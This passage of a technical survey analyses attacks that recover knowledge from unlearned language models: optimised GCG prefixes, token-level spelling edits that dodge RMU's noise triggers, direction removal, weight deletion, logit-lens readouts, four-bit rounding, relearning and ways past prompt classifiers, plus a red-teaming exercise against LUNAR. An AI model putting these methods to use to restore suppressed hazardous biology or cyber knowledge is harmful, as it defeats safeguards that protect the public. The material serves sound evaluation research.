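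They also changed what the search tries to achieve. They started from a refinement of GCG by Thompson and Sklar, which rewards a string for bringing the attacked model's activations closer to those of a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Łucki and colleagues used the original Zephyr in place of that copy. The central part of their loss is

average over tokens and layers of w × ‖h − h₀‖²

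where h is an activation in the unlearned model, h₀ is the corresponding activation in the original, and w is a weight. This measures the disturbance directly, so the search can make progress by reducing the noise even while the model's output is still gibberish.

In Thompson and Sklar's version, only the attacked model receives the optimised prefix. Łucki and colleagues got much better results when they also gave it to the original model. A long nonsense prefix changes any model's activations, so when both models receive it, the remaining difference between their activations is mostly due to RMU.

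For RMU, the search computes this loss only at layers 5, 6 and 7, which unlearning had altered, and scales it so that each layer counts about equally. This measures the disturbance where it arises, before later layers transform it. Token weights fall steadily from 2 at the start of the compared continuation to 1 at its end, because noise on one token persists on all those after it. The loss also covers the question, since the noise often begins there.

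Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. The prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 53.9%, closing about 70% of the gap with the original model. The six questions can account for at most half a percentage point of this gain. The search used no other questions, so the rest must have come from knowledge still in the model.

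The recovery was less complete than with direction removal. It was weaker in cybersecurity, where accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.3%, closing about half of the gap. Łucki and colleagues also found several strings that worked only with Zephyr's chat format or only without it. The largest difference was between 51.4% accuracy with the format and 31.2% without it.

Diamant and colleagues reported a much smaller effect in August 2026. They ran enhanced GCG on the same published RMU model, and accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.4%, closing about 14% of the gap. Their implementation did work on two other unlearned versions of Zephyr, raising accuracy by more than 20 points. One possible explanation is that they used the general form of the attack without the changes specific to RMU, such as the extra weight on early tokens. Differences in search length or choice of questions could also have contributed,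 as could chance.

Diamant and colleagues conclude from results like this one that RMU is far more robust than the other methods they tested. For the published Zephyr model, that conclusion depends on their choice of attacks. They used enhanced GCG and two conversation-only attacks, but not direction removal, which had already raised this model's score to 64.7%. They also write that no method should be able to recover truly unlearned information, and the Zephyr model fails that standard. Their RMU version of Llama-3-8B was even more resistant, scoring 28.1% in biology under attack. But unlearning had also cut its MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%, so some of its apparent robustness may be general damage.

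### Editing the question

Instead of searching for a prefix, an attacker can change the spelling of the question. Łucki and colleagues began with blind edits, trying 13 kinds of insertion at regular intervals, from after every character to after every fifteenth. The RMU model then seemed more likely to discuss hazardous topics in conversation, but its WMDP accuracy hardly changed.

The way the noise behaves suggests why. Widely spaced edits can miss a trigger word, and one missed trigger near the start is enough to spoil the rest of the question. Closely spaced edits hit every trigger, but they also garble all the words the model needs to understand the question.

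Informed edits avoid this problem by using the noise direction that direction removal estimates. The attacker runs the question through the unlearned model and measures, for each token, the cosine similarity between its activation after layer 7 and that direction. A high similarity indicates noise. The attacker changes the spelling at the first token above a chosen threshold, runs the model again, and repeats until no token exceeds the threshold. Because one trigger contaminates everything after it, fixing the earliest one can clear many later tokens, and most of the question can stay unchanged.

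With a threshold of 0.5, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on WMDP-Bio when both answered the edited questions. The edits probably lowered the original model's accuracy too, so the RMU model did not necessarily return to within 2.2 points of 64.4%. But the two models perform almost equally well on questions that no longer trigger the noise, which would be hard to explain if RMU had removed the knowledge.

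Łucki and colleagues also checked whether the edits restored the model's predictions of longer text. They had the original Zephyr write 50-token continuations of the WMDP questions, then measured the RMU model's perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text: a value of 20 means that, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The results depended on the threshold:

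| Threshold for editing | RMU model's perplexity |
|---|---|
| No edits | 2,373 |
| 0.8 | 213 |
| 0.6 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 73 |

A high threshold leaves some noise in place, while a low one requires so many edits that the question presumably becomes hard to process. The best setting reduced perplexity about a hundredfold, to roughly 16 times the original model's. The recovery looks less complete by this measure than by the multiple-choice scores.

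The attacker needs a model's activations to find where to make the edits, but the edited question is ordinary text that anyone can send. Łucki and colleagues gave the questions they had edited for Zephyr to an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, and its accuracy improved by up to 29%. RMU's developers had in mind a customer who sees only a model's outputs, and such a customer could work out the edits on an open model and use them on a hosted one. But Zephyr and Mixtral both derive from Mistral's models and split text into tokens in much the same way, so the edits may work less well on an unrelated model.

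### Detectors in front of an unchanged model

Some methods put the trigger outside the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a small classifier to recognise prompts about the forgotten subject. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system corrupts the vectors that represent its tokens before passing them to the language model. The model's weights never change. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 24.7% on WMDP-Bio and stayed at 58.9% on MMLU, a better result than RMU's on both tests. Liu and colleagues designed the method for hosted models, and they aim only to make the outputs resemble those of a model that never had the knowledge. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the classifier. A customer would have to get a prompt past the classifier, so the attack shifts from the language model to a much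 smaller one. Łucki and colleagues argue that this makes the method a safety filter and not unlearning. In what they call a preliminary sketch, without experiments, they suggest that unusual spellings might evade a detector that judges tokens one by one, and that known attacks on text classifiers might work against one that judges whole prompts. Liu and colleagues tested their classifiers on jailbreak prompts and report that the classifiers caught such attempts, and that simple additions to the training data improved detection further.

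## Attacks on gradient ascent and preference-based forgetting

RMU's loss specifies what a model's activations should become, so an attacker can infer roughly what to look for. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO specify only how probable certain outputs should be. Many changes to the weights would satisfy them, so the attacker has to find out which one the training produced.

### The three losses

Let p be the probability that the model under training gives to a forget-set answer, such as "Berlin" for the question about Germany, and let p₀ be the probability that the original model gave it. The ratio r = p/p₀ starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. Let s be the same ratio for a refusal. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, compare three losses, which in this notation are

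gradient ascent: average of log p

NPO: (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

DPO: (1/β) × average of log(1 + (r/s)^β)

The averages run over the forget set, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

The gradient-ascent loss has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p, the probability of the answer, approaches zero. Each step lowers the logit for "Berlin" in proportion to 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 when the answer has a probability of 90% to 0.99 when it has a probability of 1%. Training therefore keeps changing the weights at full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw this effect on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. When they used gradient ascent to forget 1% of the authors, the model came closest to one retrained without them at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically.

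NPO replaces log p with an expression that levels off. To see what this does to each step, write r^β as e^(β log r) and differentiate the loss with respect to log r. The β that comes down from the exponent cancels the one in front, which leaves

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent pushes down log p, and since p₀ is fixed, log r changes by the same amount. An NPO step is therefore a gradient-ascent step multiplied by this factor. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. It falls to 0.48 at r = 10⁻⁵, to about 0.18 at r = 10⁻¹⁰ and to 0.02 at r = 10⁻²⁰. Because r applies to the whole answer, r = 10⁻¹⁰ for a ten-token answer means only that each token has become a tenth as probable. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

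The factor depends only on the answer's probability, so if training has made "Berlin" improbable by blocking it in the last few layers, the pressure fades just as it would if every trace of the fact were gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, for a simple logistic model, that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The slower drift protects the model's other abilities, but it may also leave whatever stores the fact intact.

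DPO's loss depends only on r/s, so training can reduce it by making the refusal more probable instead of the answer less probable. Suppose each token of a ten-token refusal goes from a probability of 10% to nearly 100%, so that s is about 10¹⁰. With β = 0.1, the pressure on the answer then drops to 18% of its starting level, as it would if the answer had become ten billion times less probable. The answer does lose some probability to the refusal's first token. But "Berlin" can remain much more probable than "Madrid" and "Paris" among the replies the model would give if it didn't refuse.

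Łucki and colleagues trained NPO and DPO with unwanted responses that began with the letter of the correct option. Both methods therefore lowered the probability of the token that the WMDP test measures, which helps explain why even the DPO model scored near chance on a test that ignores refusals.

### Neurons that suppress the answer

A model can make an answer less probable by weakening the neurons that support it or by strengthening others that oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to measure which of these happens. For every neuron, by which they mean a single number in the output of an attention or feed-forward matrix, they compute

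attribution = h × (∂P/∂h)

where h is the neuron's value and P is the probability of the correct answer. A positive attribution means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means that it suppresses it. A neuron has one attribution per input token, so they keep the most positive and the most negative ones and average each over the forget set. They then compare these averages before and after unlearning.

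Suppose one neuron has an attribution of +0.2 for "Berlin" both before and after unlearning, while another goes from 0 to −0.3. The total falls from +0.2 to −0.1, so the two neurons together no longer support the answer, but the first still supports it as much as before. Anything that disrupts the second neuron could bring the answer back.

For most of the methods they tested on Llama-3.2-3B, suppression grew by more than support shrank. They looked most closely at gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. With this method, support shrank only in the last layers, and suppression grew mainly in the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws from earlier ones. A model altered in this way might still store the fact about Germany but fail to look it up when asked.

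Some of this pattern could be an artifact of the measure. The derivative of a probability P is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.05 when P is 95% and 0.22 when P is 33%. If unlearning only lowered the model's probability from 95% to 33%, every attribution, positive or negative, could grow more than fourfold without any neuron changing its role. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that positive attributions also grew under gradient difference, though they interpret the growth as competition between supporting and suppressing neurons. Other evidence is needed to tell these explanations apart.

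Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether each intermediate layer gave a higher probability to the right answer or to a randomly chosen wrong one. In layers 18 to 27 of the gradient-difference model, the right answer had the higher probability only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this excessive unlearning. An attacker who always picked the less probable option would be right about 80% of the time. Those layers must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to rank the right ones last so consistently.

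### Retraining, and a penalty on suppression

If suppression is fragile, a little further training should undo it. Yang and colleagues unlearned facts about celebrities from FaithUn, a set of 664 questions with three options each, then ran two relearning attacks. In one, they retrained the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In the other, they retrained it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The table gives the highest accuracy reached on forgotten questions.

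| Method | Llama-3.2, 10% of forget set | Llama-3.2, Alpaca | Qwen-2.5, 10% of forget set | Qwen-2.5, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

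Every model starts from 0%, because the test excludes the questions that the unlearned model still got right. Each question has three options, so a model that guessed at random after retraining would score about 33%. Most of the Alpaca results are no higher than that, so they are not good evidence that unrelated training brings the facts back. The exception is gradient ascent on Qwen, at 63.6%. The evidence is clearer for retraining on part of the forget set, where gradient ascent scores well above 33% on both models. But the forget set has only about 33 questions before the exclusions, so one question is worth at least three percentage points.

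SSIUU, in the last row, is the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose. It adds a penalty to the gradient-difference loss:

loss = gradient-difference loss + λ × sum of (attribution now − attribution at the previous step)²

The sum covers only parameters with negative attributions, so training can still weaken parameters that support the answer but is penalized for strengthening those that suppress it. To save computation, SSIUU calculates attributions for individual weights instead of neurons.

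After retraining on 10% of the forget set, Llama's accuracy on the forgotten facts was 14.8% with SSIUU, compared with 48.1% with gradient difference alone. SSIUU also retained slightly more of the other celebrity facts (84.7% against 81.0%). Support for the forgotten answers fell across many layers, and the logit lens result was close to 50%. When Yang and colleagues retrained on 30% of the forget set, accuracy with SSIUU was 14.3% on Llama and 29.4% on Qwen. The results were less favourable on TOFU, where they score the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Retraining on 10% of the forget set raised SSIUU's overlap from 17.8% to 31.8%, compared with 45.4% after retraining for gradient difference and 87.4% for DPO. NPO has no score because it collapsed on this benchmark.

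These results suggest that SSIUU is promising, but they don't establish that it removes the facts. A score below 33% may only mean that retraining left the model's wrong answers in place. The SSIUU model's attributions barely changed under attack (their correlation before and after was 0.99), which fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues also looked at scores under the same attacks when choosing λ. The FaithUn model was highly vulnerable with λ = 0.0001 and began to lose other knowledge at 0.01.

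An attacker or a tester might look for a weakness in the penalty. It compares each step with the previous one, not with the original model, so gradual changes add little to it. A suppressing attribution that grows by 1 in a single step adds 1 to the sum of squares, while the same growth spread evenly over 100 steps adds only 0.01 in total.

### Deleting directions and weights

Łucki and colleagues attacked suppression directly in their NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr. The table leaves out their fine-tuning results. Shares in the table are percentages of the gap between each unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio and the original model's 64.4%.

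| Attack | NPO: WMDP-Bio | Share of the gap | NPO: MMLU | DPO: WMDP-Bio | Share of the gap | DPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | – | 52.1% | 27.9% | – | 49.7% |
| Direction removal at every layer | 45.1% | 45% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 62% | 46.7% |
| Deleting suppressing weights | 40.4% | 31% | 50.0% | 50.4% | 62% | 50.4% |
| Enhanced GCG | 46.0% | 47% | – | 49.0% | 58% | – |
| Logit lens, best layer | 38.6% | 26% | – | 48.2% | 56% | – |

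Direction removal recovered everything that RMU had suppressed, which fits with RMU adding much the same vector to the model's activations on all hazardous text. The NPO and DPO losses don't require a shared vector, yet averaging over many questions still finds directions that matter for unlearning. Training must have made the model respond to many different questions in a similar way.

The response is spread across the model's layers, though. With RMU, deleting the direction at layer 7 alone had brought accuracy to 56.7%. With NPO and DPO, Łucki and colleagues tried five single layers spread across the model and reached at most about 38%, at layer 15. They conclude that every layer can detect hazardous input to some extent. An attacker has to intervene at every layer, and each intervention also deletes something the model needs. Removing the direction lowered the NPO model's MMLU score by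 6.5 points but didn't lower the RMU model's.

The choice of comparison text affected the results. When Łucki and colleagues contrasted the NPO model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on Wikipedia text, without using the original model, accuracy rose to 49.4%, recovering 57% of the gap. A parallel run that did use the original model reached 45.7%, so the attacker with less access did better. For DPO, contrasting hazardous questions with MMLU questions gave 56.1%, the same as using the original model in that run. This is well above the 50.7% in the table, so recovery varies by several points between versions of the same attack.

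On the model unlearned with NPO, direction removal lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 32.7% to 23.4% and MMLU to 25.6%, which is chance level. The attack had destroyed the model's general capabilities, so the lower cybersecurity score is not evidence that the knowledge was gone. Deleting a single direction at layer 15 left MMLU at 55.4% and raised cybersecurity accuracy to 35.0%, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

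The weight-deletion attack tests more directly whether suppression has a location. The attacker takes these steps:

1. Score every weight by how much the model's loss on forget-set text would change if the weight were zero. A quick estimate is the size of the weight multiplied by the size of its gradient.
2. Score every weight in the same way on general questions.
3. Find the weights that score high on the forget set but not on the general questions.
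4. Set those weights to zero.

In an ordinary model, this procedure would destroy knowledge of a subject, since it deletes the weights that matter most for that subject. In an unlearned model, those weights include the ones that suppress the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues deleted 2.0% of the weights in the NPO model, 2.4% in the DPO model and 0.9% in the RMU model, and accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by at least ten points in all three. Deleting weights can't add facts about biology, so the remaining weights must have already contained them.

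The result supports Yang and colleagues' account without relying on their attribution measure, although the two groups used different models and data. The importance score ignores signs, so it does not distinguish weights that support the answer from weights that suppress it, and the attacker probably deletes some of both. A signed score, such as Yang and colleagues' attribution, could improve the attack by selecting only the suppressing weights. This might help most against NPO, where weight deletion recovered only 31% of the gap.

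Enhanced GCG, which optimises a prefix to bring the model's activations closer to the original model's, did about as well as direction removal without directly editing weights or activations. Łucki and colleagues had edited the spelling of questions to avoid triggering RMU's noise, and these questions also elicited more knowledge from the NPO and DPO models, even though neither method adds such noise. All three models may rely partly on the surface form of hazardous words.

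### Reading answers from earlier layers

If a model suppresses an answer only near its output, an attacker may be able to read the answer from earlier layers. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used this idea to build two attacks in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*. Both use the logit lens to turn each layer's activations into probabilities for every token, then produce a list of 20 candidate answers. An attack succeeds if the deleted answer is on the list. They argue that this standard is realistic because an attacker may be able to try several passwords, or harass someone at several possible addresses.

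The Head Projection attack lists the most probable tokens at several layers. The Probability Delta attack looks for the tokens whose probability changes most between consecutive layers. Suppose the probability of "Berlin" is 1% at one layer, 6% at the next and almost zero from then on, while "the" stays at 20% throughout. "Berlin" may never be among the most probable tokens, but the Probability Delta attack can find it because its probability rises and falls suddenly.

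Patil and colleagues tested the attacks on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, from which they deleted 587 facts one at a time. They tried several deletion techniques on the same facts, though not NPO. The techniques included ROME, which calculates a change to a single matrix, and constrained fine-tuning of that matrix. With either one, the developer can aim to lower the answer's probability, as gradient ascent does, or to raise that of a stock reply.

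| Technique | Aim | Head Projection | Probability Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Lower the answer's probability | 22.2% | 25.4% |
| ROME | Reply "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% |
| ROME | Reply "I don't know" | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| Fine-tuning | Lower the answer's probability | 47.5% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Reply "dummy" | 78.9% | 80.7% |

With ROME, teaching the model to say "I don't know" left the answer readable more than twice as often as lowering the answer's probability did. The logit-lens results of Łucki and colleagues show the same pattern, with 48.2% for DPO and 38.6% for NPO. Teaching a stock reply seems to leave more of the answer in the intermediate layers, which is expected because training can satisfy that loss without changing the stored answer much.

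Fine-tuning to lower an answer's probability is the closest of these settings to gradient ascent, and there comparing consecutive layers exposed the answer 93.0% of the time, about twice as often as reading the layers separately. Łucki and colleagues read one layer at a time, so their 38.6% for NPO may understate what the intermediate layers reveal. However, the fine-tuning was also imprecise, lowering the model's accuracy on closely related facts by 27 points, compared with 9 points for ROME with the same aim.

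A list of 20 candidates will sometimes include the right answer by luck. For example, a model that had never read about Germany might still list Berlin among 20 European cities. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

One defence against these attacks is to train the intermediate layers to spread their probability evenly over all tokens. With ROME, this reduced the success of Head Projection from 22.2% to 1.7%, and of Probability Delta from 25.4% to 2.4%. It worked much less well with a related technique that edits several layers, where both attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time. It also gave no protection against reworded questions. When Patil and colleagues asked for the deleted fact in four machine-generated paraphrases and sampled five answers to each, they recovered it 28% of the time.

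Gradient ascent also seems to depend on the wording it trained on. Ren and colleagues describe an attack by Schwarzschild and colleagues on TOFU. The unlearned model typically invents an answer to a forgotten question, but it can still give the correct one when the prompt contains only part of the question. The loss covers particular question-answer pairs and doesn't guarantee that the effect will extend to other prompts.

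### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, a step known as quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this alone can undo unlearning. The simplest form of quantization rounds every weight w in a block to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest |w| in the block) / 2^(N − 1)

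and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the step size is 0.1 with four bits and 0.00625 with eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.310 to 0.318. Four-bit rounding turns both values into 0.3, so the change disappears. Eight-bit rounding gives 0.3125 and 0.31875, and the change survives. Only weights that happen to lie near a rounding boundary end up different after four-bit rounding.

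Developers deliberately keep the weight changes from unlearning small. The benchmarks that Zhang, Wang and colleagues surveyed use learning rates of at most 10⁻⁵, whereas the developers of Llama 3 trained their eight-billion-parameter model at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. A retain-set term limits these changes further. When the weights are rounded, the unlearned model can therefore be almost the same as the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

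The experiments covered gradient ascent and NPO, alone and with two kinds of retain-set term, on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Across the methods with a retain-set term, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and four-bit rounding raised this to 83%. For one version of gradient ascent on the novels, the share rose from 13% to about 89%.

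When rounding an unlearned model's weights restores knowledge, that is unusually clear evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. Rounding uses no forget-set text, training or copy of the original model, so it can't supply the missing facts. A company could also restore the knowledge by accident if it tested its unlearned model at full precision, found nothing wrong, and then compressed the model for release.

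The obvious remedy is to change the model more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and, to limit the damage, updated only the parts of the model most tied to the forget set. This helped, but they report that the method is very sensitive to its settings and can leave the model unstable. Developers adopted small updates and retain-set terms because gradient ascent without them ruins models.

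### Finding out what a model has forgotten

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows what to ask about, but sometimes the topic itself is secret. If a medical AI assistant refuses to discuss a particular patient in connection with a particular treatment, the refusal reveals the connection. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can search for such refusals using only the model's written replies.

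The attacker starts with questions that the developer didn't ask the model to forget and separates them into names and question templates. Trying every name in every template would take too many queries, so the attacker keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is, and uses these estimates to choose the next question. A refusal makes the name more suspicious, while a template that draws refusals for many unrelated names is given less weight. At the end, the attacker puts the most suspicious names into all the templates and keeps the questions that draw the strongest refusals.

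Au and colleagues tested the search on DPO, NPO and LUNAR, a method that redirects activations toward refusals. The search identified the forgotten names with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, with up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every possibility. NPO is an interesting case because its loss contains no example of a refusal. The search recovers questions but not answers, so it doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge. It also depends on the forgotten questions resembling the retained ones, as they do in the three benchmarks used, two of which consist of a few dozen templates filled in with different names.

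### Does NPO forget more deeply?

Łucki and colleagues write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning", because their attacks generally recovered less from it than from RMU or DPO. One possible reason for the lower recovery is that NPO removes some of the knowledge. Ren and colleagues note that no theory guarantees that methods based on gradient ascent remove knowledge, and no direct evidence shows that they do, so low recovery is about the best argument available for removal. NPO's low logit-lens score also fits this explanation, but RMU scored even lower, at 31.8%, and its knowledge was almost entirely intact.

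General damage is another possible explanation. NPO lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and direction removal lowered it further. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that damage reduces a model's margin over guessing by the same proportion on MMLU and WMDP-Bio. The original model's margin is 33.1 points on MMLU and 39.4 points on WMDP-Bio. After direction removal with Wikipedia text for contrast, the NPO model scored 45.4% on MMLU, which leaves 62% of the original margin. The same proportion on WMDP-Bio would give a score of 49.3%, and the actual score was 49.4%.

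By this measure, the attacked model was no worse at hazardous biology than at everything else. The same calculation predicts 50.8% for the DPO model after direction removal, which scored 50.7%, and 63.4% for the RMU model, which scored 64.7%. The assumption is crude, and the close agreement is partly luck. The calculation fails for weight deletion, which left NPO with an MMLU score of 50.0%. The predicted biology score is then about 55%, but the actual score was 40.4%. Still, the calculation shows that NPO's lower recovery needn't mean that any biology knowledge is missing, because damage from the attack itself could account for much of the shortfall.

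That damage suggests that direction removal doesn't suit NPO very well. Łucki and colleagues based the technique on earlier work showing that a single direction governs refusals. NPO's suppression seems to involve every layer, so the attacker has to make many removals, each of which reduces the model's general ability. An attack built for suppression spread across layers might recover more with less damage. But enhanced GCG works quite differently and reached similar scores, 46.0% normally and 49.4% when the questions were in Zephyr's chat format, so the limit may lie in the model rather than the attacks.

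The comparison with DPO is also complicated by the different settings Łucki and colleagues used to train the two models. They chose the settings that worked best for each method, which for biology meant a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and three passes through the data for NPO, but 10⁻⁶ and two passes for DPO. NPO may appear to unlearn more deeply partly because its learning rate was ten times as high. Its advantage also does not hold in every experiment. When Yang and colleagues retrained unlearned Qwen models on 30% of the forget set, the NPO model reached 47.9%, about the same as the RMU model's 46.7%.

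Unlearning may still have removed some knowledge, particularly since weight deletion recovered so little. But the evidence for this comes from attacks that either damaged the model or recovered only part of the knowledge, for reasons nobody has established. Rounding the Zephyr NPO model's weights to four bits would be an easy further test. The model's developers used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same as in one of the benchmarks that Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite to explain why rounding recovers unlearned knowledge.

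## Attacks on methods that redirect activations toward refusals

NPO's suppression seems to involve every layer of the model, which makes it awkward to attack, whereas LUNAR changes only one matrix in one layer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues introduced LUNAR in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), attacked it, and concluded that it resists attackers who have the model's weights. In 2026, an independent red-teaming exercise recovered the forgotten answers both by removing the edit's effect and by training the model to avoid it.

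### One matrix, one added vector

LUNAR relies on something chat models can already do. When someone asks for the capital of an invented country, a well-trained model replies that it has no such information. LUNAR moves forget-set activations to where the model's activations lie when it gives replies of that kind. At one chosen layer, the developer computes

d = (average activation on reference prompts) − (average activation on forget-set prompts)

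The reference prompts are ones the model already declines, either harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. The developer then trains the layer to keep its original activation, h₀, on retain-set text and to produce h₀ + d on forget-set text, changing only the output matrix of the layer's feed-forward block. For Llama-2-7B, Shen and colleagues chose layer 19 because redirection there gave replies that most resembled an admission of ignorance and least resembled an objection to a harmful request.

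Much of the testing of LUNAR used PISTOL, a set of 20 invented contracts between invented companies, with 20 questions about each. The model was fine-tuned on all the contracts, then made to forget one. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply. LUNAR lowered Llama-2-7B's score to 0.007 on the forgotten contract and kept it at 0.922 on the others. With RMU, the scores were 0.575 and 0.885. RMU works best when the forget and retain sets have little in common, and here they differ in little more than names and numbers.

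The unlearned models also responded very differently when asked for the forgotten contract's effective date. The RMU model produced digits and repeated fragments, while the LUNAR model replied that it couldn't determine the date and correctly named both companies. RMU uses a random vector to move activations to a region where the later layers have no useful behaviour, whereas LUNAR moves them to one from which those layers already produce sensible sentences. To name the companies, the LUNAR model's later layers must have received information about the question, so the redirection can't have erased it.

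Redirecting activations toward refusals can make a model refuse requests outside the forget set. When Dang and colleagues used a refusal vector in their study of meaningful targets, the share of harmless instructions that Llama-3-8B refused rose from 3.8% to 100%. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the problem. Their retain set was Wikipedia text, which has few examples of answering requests. LUNAR's retain set consists of questions much like the forgotten ones, which may be why its refusals spread less.

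### The developers' own attacks

Shen and colleagues designed two attacks around LUNAR. One skips the edited layers, on the theory that the residual stream carries enough information past them for the rest of the model to answer. The other reverses the redirection by subtracting d from the activations. They also tested rounding the weights to four bits and rewording the questions. These tests used a version of LUNAR that edits several layers (three in Llama-2-7B). The last column gives the score of a model fine-tuned on every contract except the forgotten one.

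| Model | No attack | Skipping layers | Subtracting d | Four-bit rounding | Rewording | Never saw the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.007 | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.019 | 0.341 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.261 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.012 | 0.115 | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.330 |

Every attack left the score well below the roughly 0.3 that a model with no knowledge of the contract should get by guessing. Guessing sometimes works because some questions have only two plausible answers, such as whether the customer or the seller pays for shipping. An attack that removed the refusals and left a working model should have raised the score to about that level, even if the model remembered nothing about the contract. The attacked models were therefore still refusing or could no longer answer properly, so their low scores are weak evidence about whether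 they still had the knowledge.

Damage to the model is the more likely explanation for the results of the layer-skipping attack. When asked for the seller's name, the attacked Llama model produced "Qmindflaye", and it gave an address as "8qkle Fieldgay,". Skipping a layer removes the layer's normal contribution as well as the edit. Skipping the same three layers in the original model would be a useful control. If the original model also produced "Qmindflaye", the attack would be uninformative.

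The rounding result is more convincing. Rounding undoes gradient ascent and NPO because they change each weight only slightly. LUNAR makes large changes to a few weights, and these changes survive rounding, as Shen and colleagues intended. Its learning rate for Llama-2-7B on PISTOL is 10⁻², 500 times the rate used for gradient ascent.

They also applied the logit lens and found only unrelated tokens at layers 18 and 19. But LUNAR doesn't change anything before layer 19, and they measured no difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at layer 18. The lens would therefore find the same unrelated tokens at layer 18 of the original model, which knows the answers, so finding them there can't be evidence of forgetting.

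### Why the edit is close to rank one

The red-teaming exercise applied LUNAR to one layer of Llama-2-7B, again with PISTOL contracts. The red-teamer subtracted the original weights from the unlearned ones and found that the difference was close to a rank-one matrix.

A matrix has rank one when all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (4, −4) turns the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 2) into (2, 4), and the input (2, 2) into (0, 0). Every output is a multiple of (2, 4), and the input determines only the multiple, which here is its first number minus its second. If questions about Germany and Spain arrive as (2, 1) and (3, 2), and ordinary questions arrive with two equal numbers, adding this matrix to a layer's weights adds (2, 4) to the layer's output for the forgotten questions and doesn't change its output for the ordinary ones.

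This structure follows from LUNAR's objective. Let x be the vector that enters the output matrix. Training asks for a change of d when x comes from forget-set text and a change of zero when it comes from retain-set text. Shen and colleagues derive a formula for the best matrix, and if one leaves out a small stabilising term, it rearranges to

W = W₀ + d qᵀ

where W₀ is the original matrix and q is the vector for which q·x comes closest to 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on retain-set tokens. The added part has rank one, and its effect on any token is to add (q·x) times d. In practice, Shen and colleagues train the matrix step by step instead of using the formula, so the match needn't be exact.

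The formula also suggests why subtracting d failed. The attack assumes that the edit added exactly d, but the amount added depends on the token. Questions about different contracts often begin with the same words, such as "What was the effective date of the contract between". Later words can't affect the activations of these opening words, so those activations are the same whichever contract the question is about. Training can't both add d to them and leave them unchanged, and may settle somewhere in between. If it adds half of d, subtracting all of d leaves the activations off by the same amount in the opposite direction. Shen and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that training never brings the loss to zero and so subtraction doesn't restore the original activations. They add that a broad region of activations produces refusals, while recalling a fact requires precise activations,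 so a small error is enough to produce a wrong answer.

### Removing the edit's direction

Direction removal doesn't depend on how much of d each token carries. The method had already restored nearly all the biology knowledge in the model whose activations Dang and colleagues pushed toward a refusal vector. Against LUNAR, the red-teamer first tried direction removal with access to the original weights. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, gave the main direction of the difference between the original and edited weights. Removing that direction from the edited layer's output restored every answer on the first try.

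The result shows that a single direction accounted for all of the forgetting. It is also the exercise's strongest evidence that the answers were still in the model, because one direction can't contain a contract's dates, prices and addresses.

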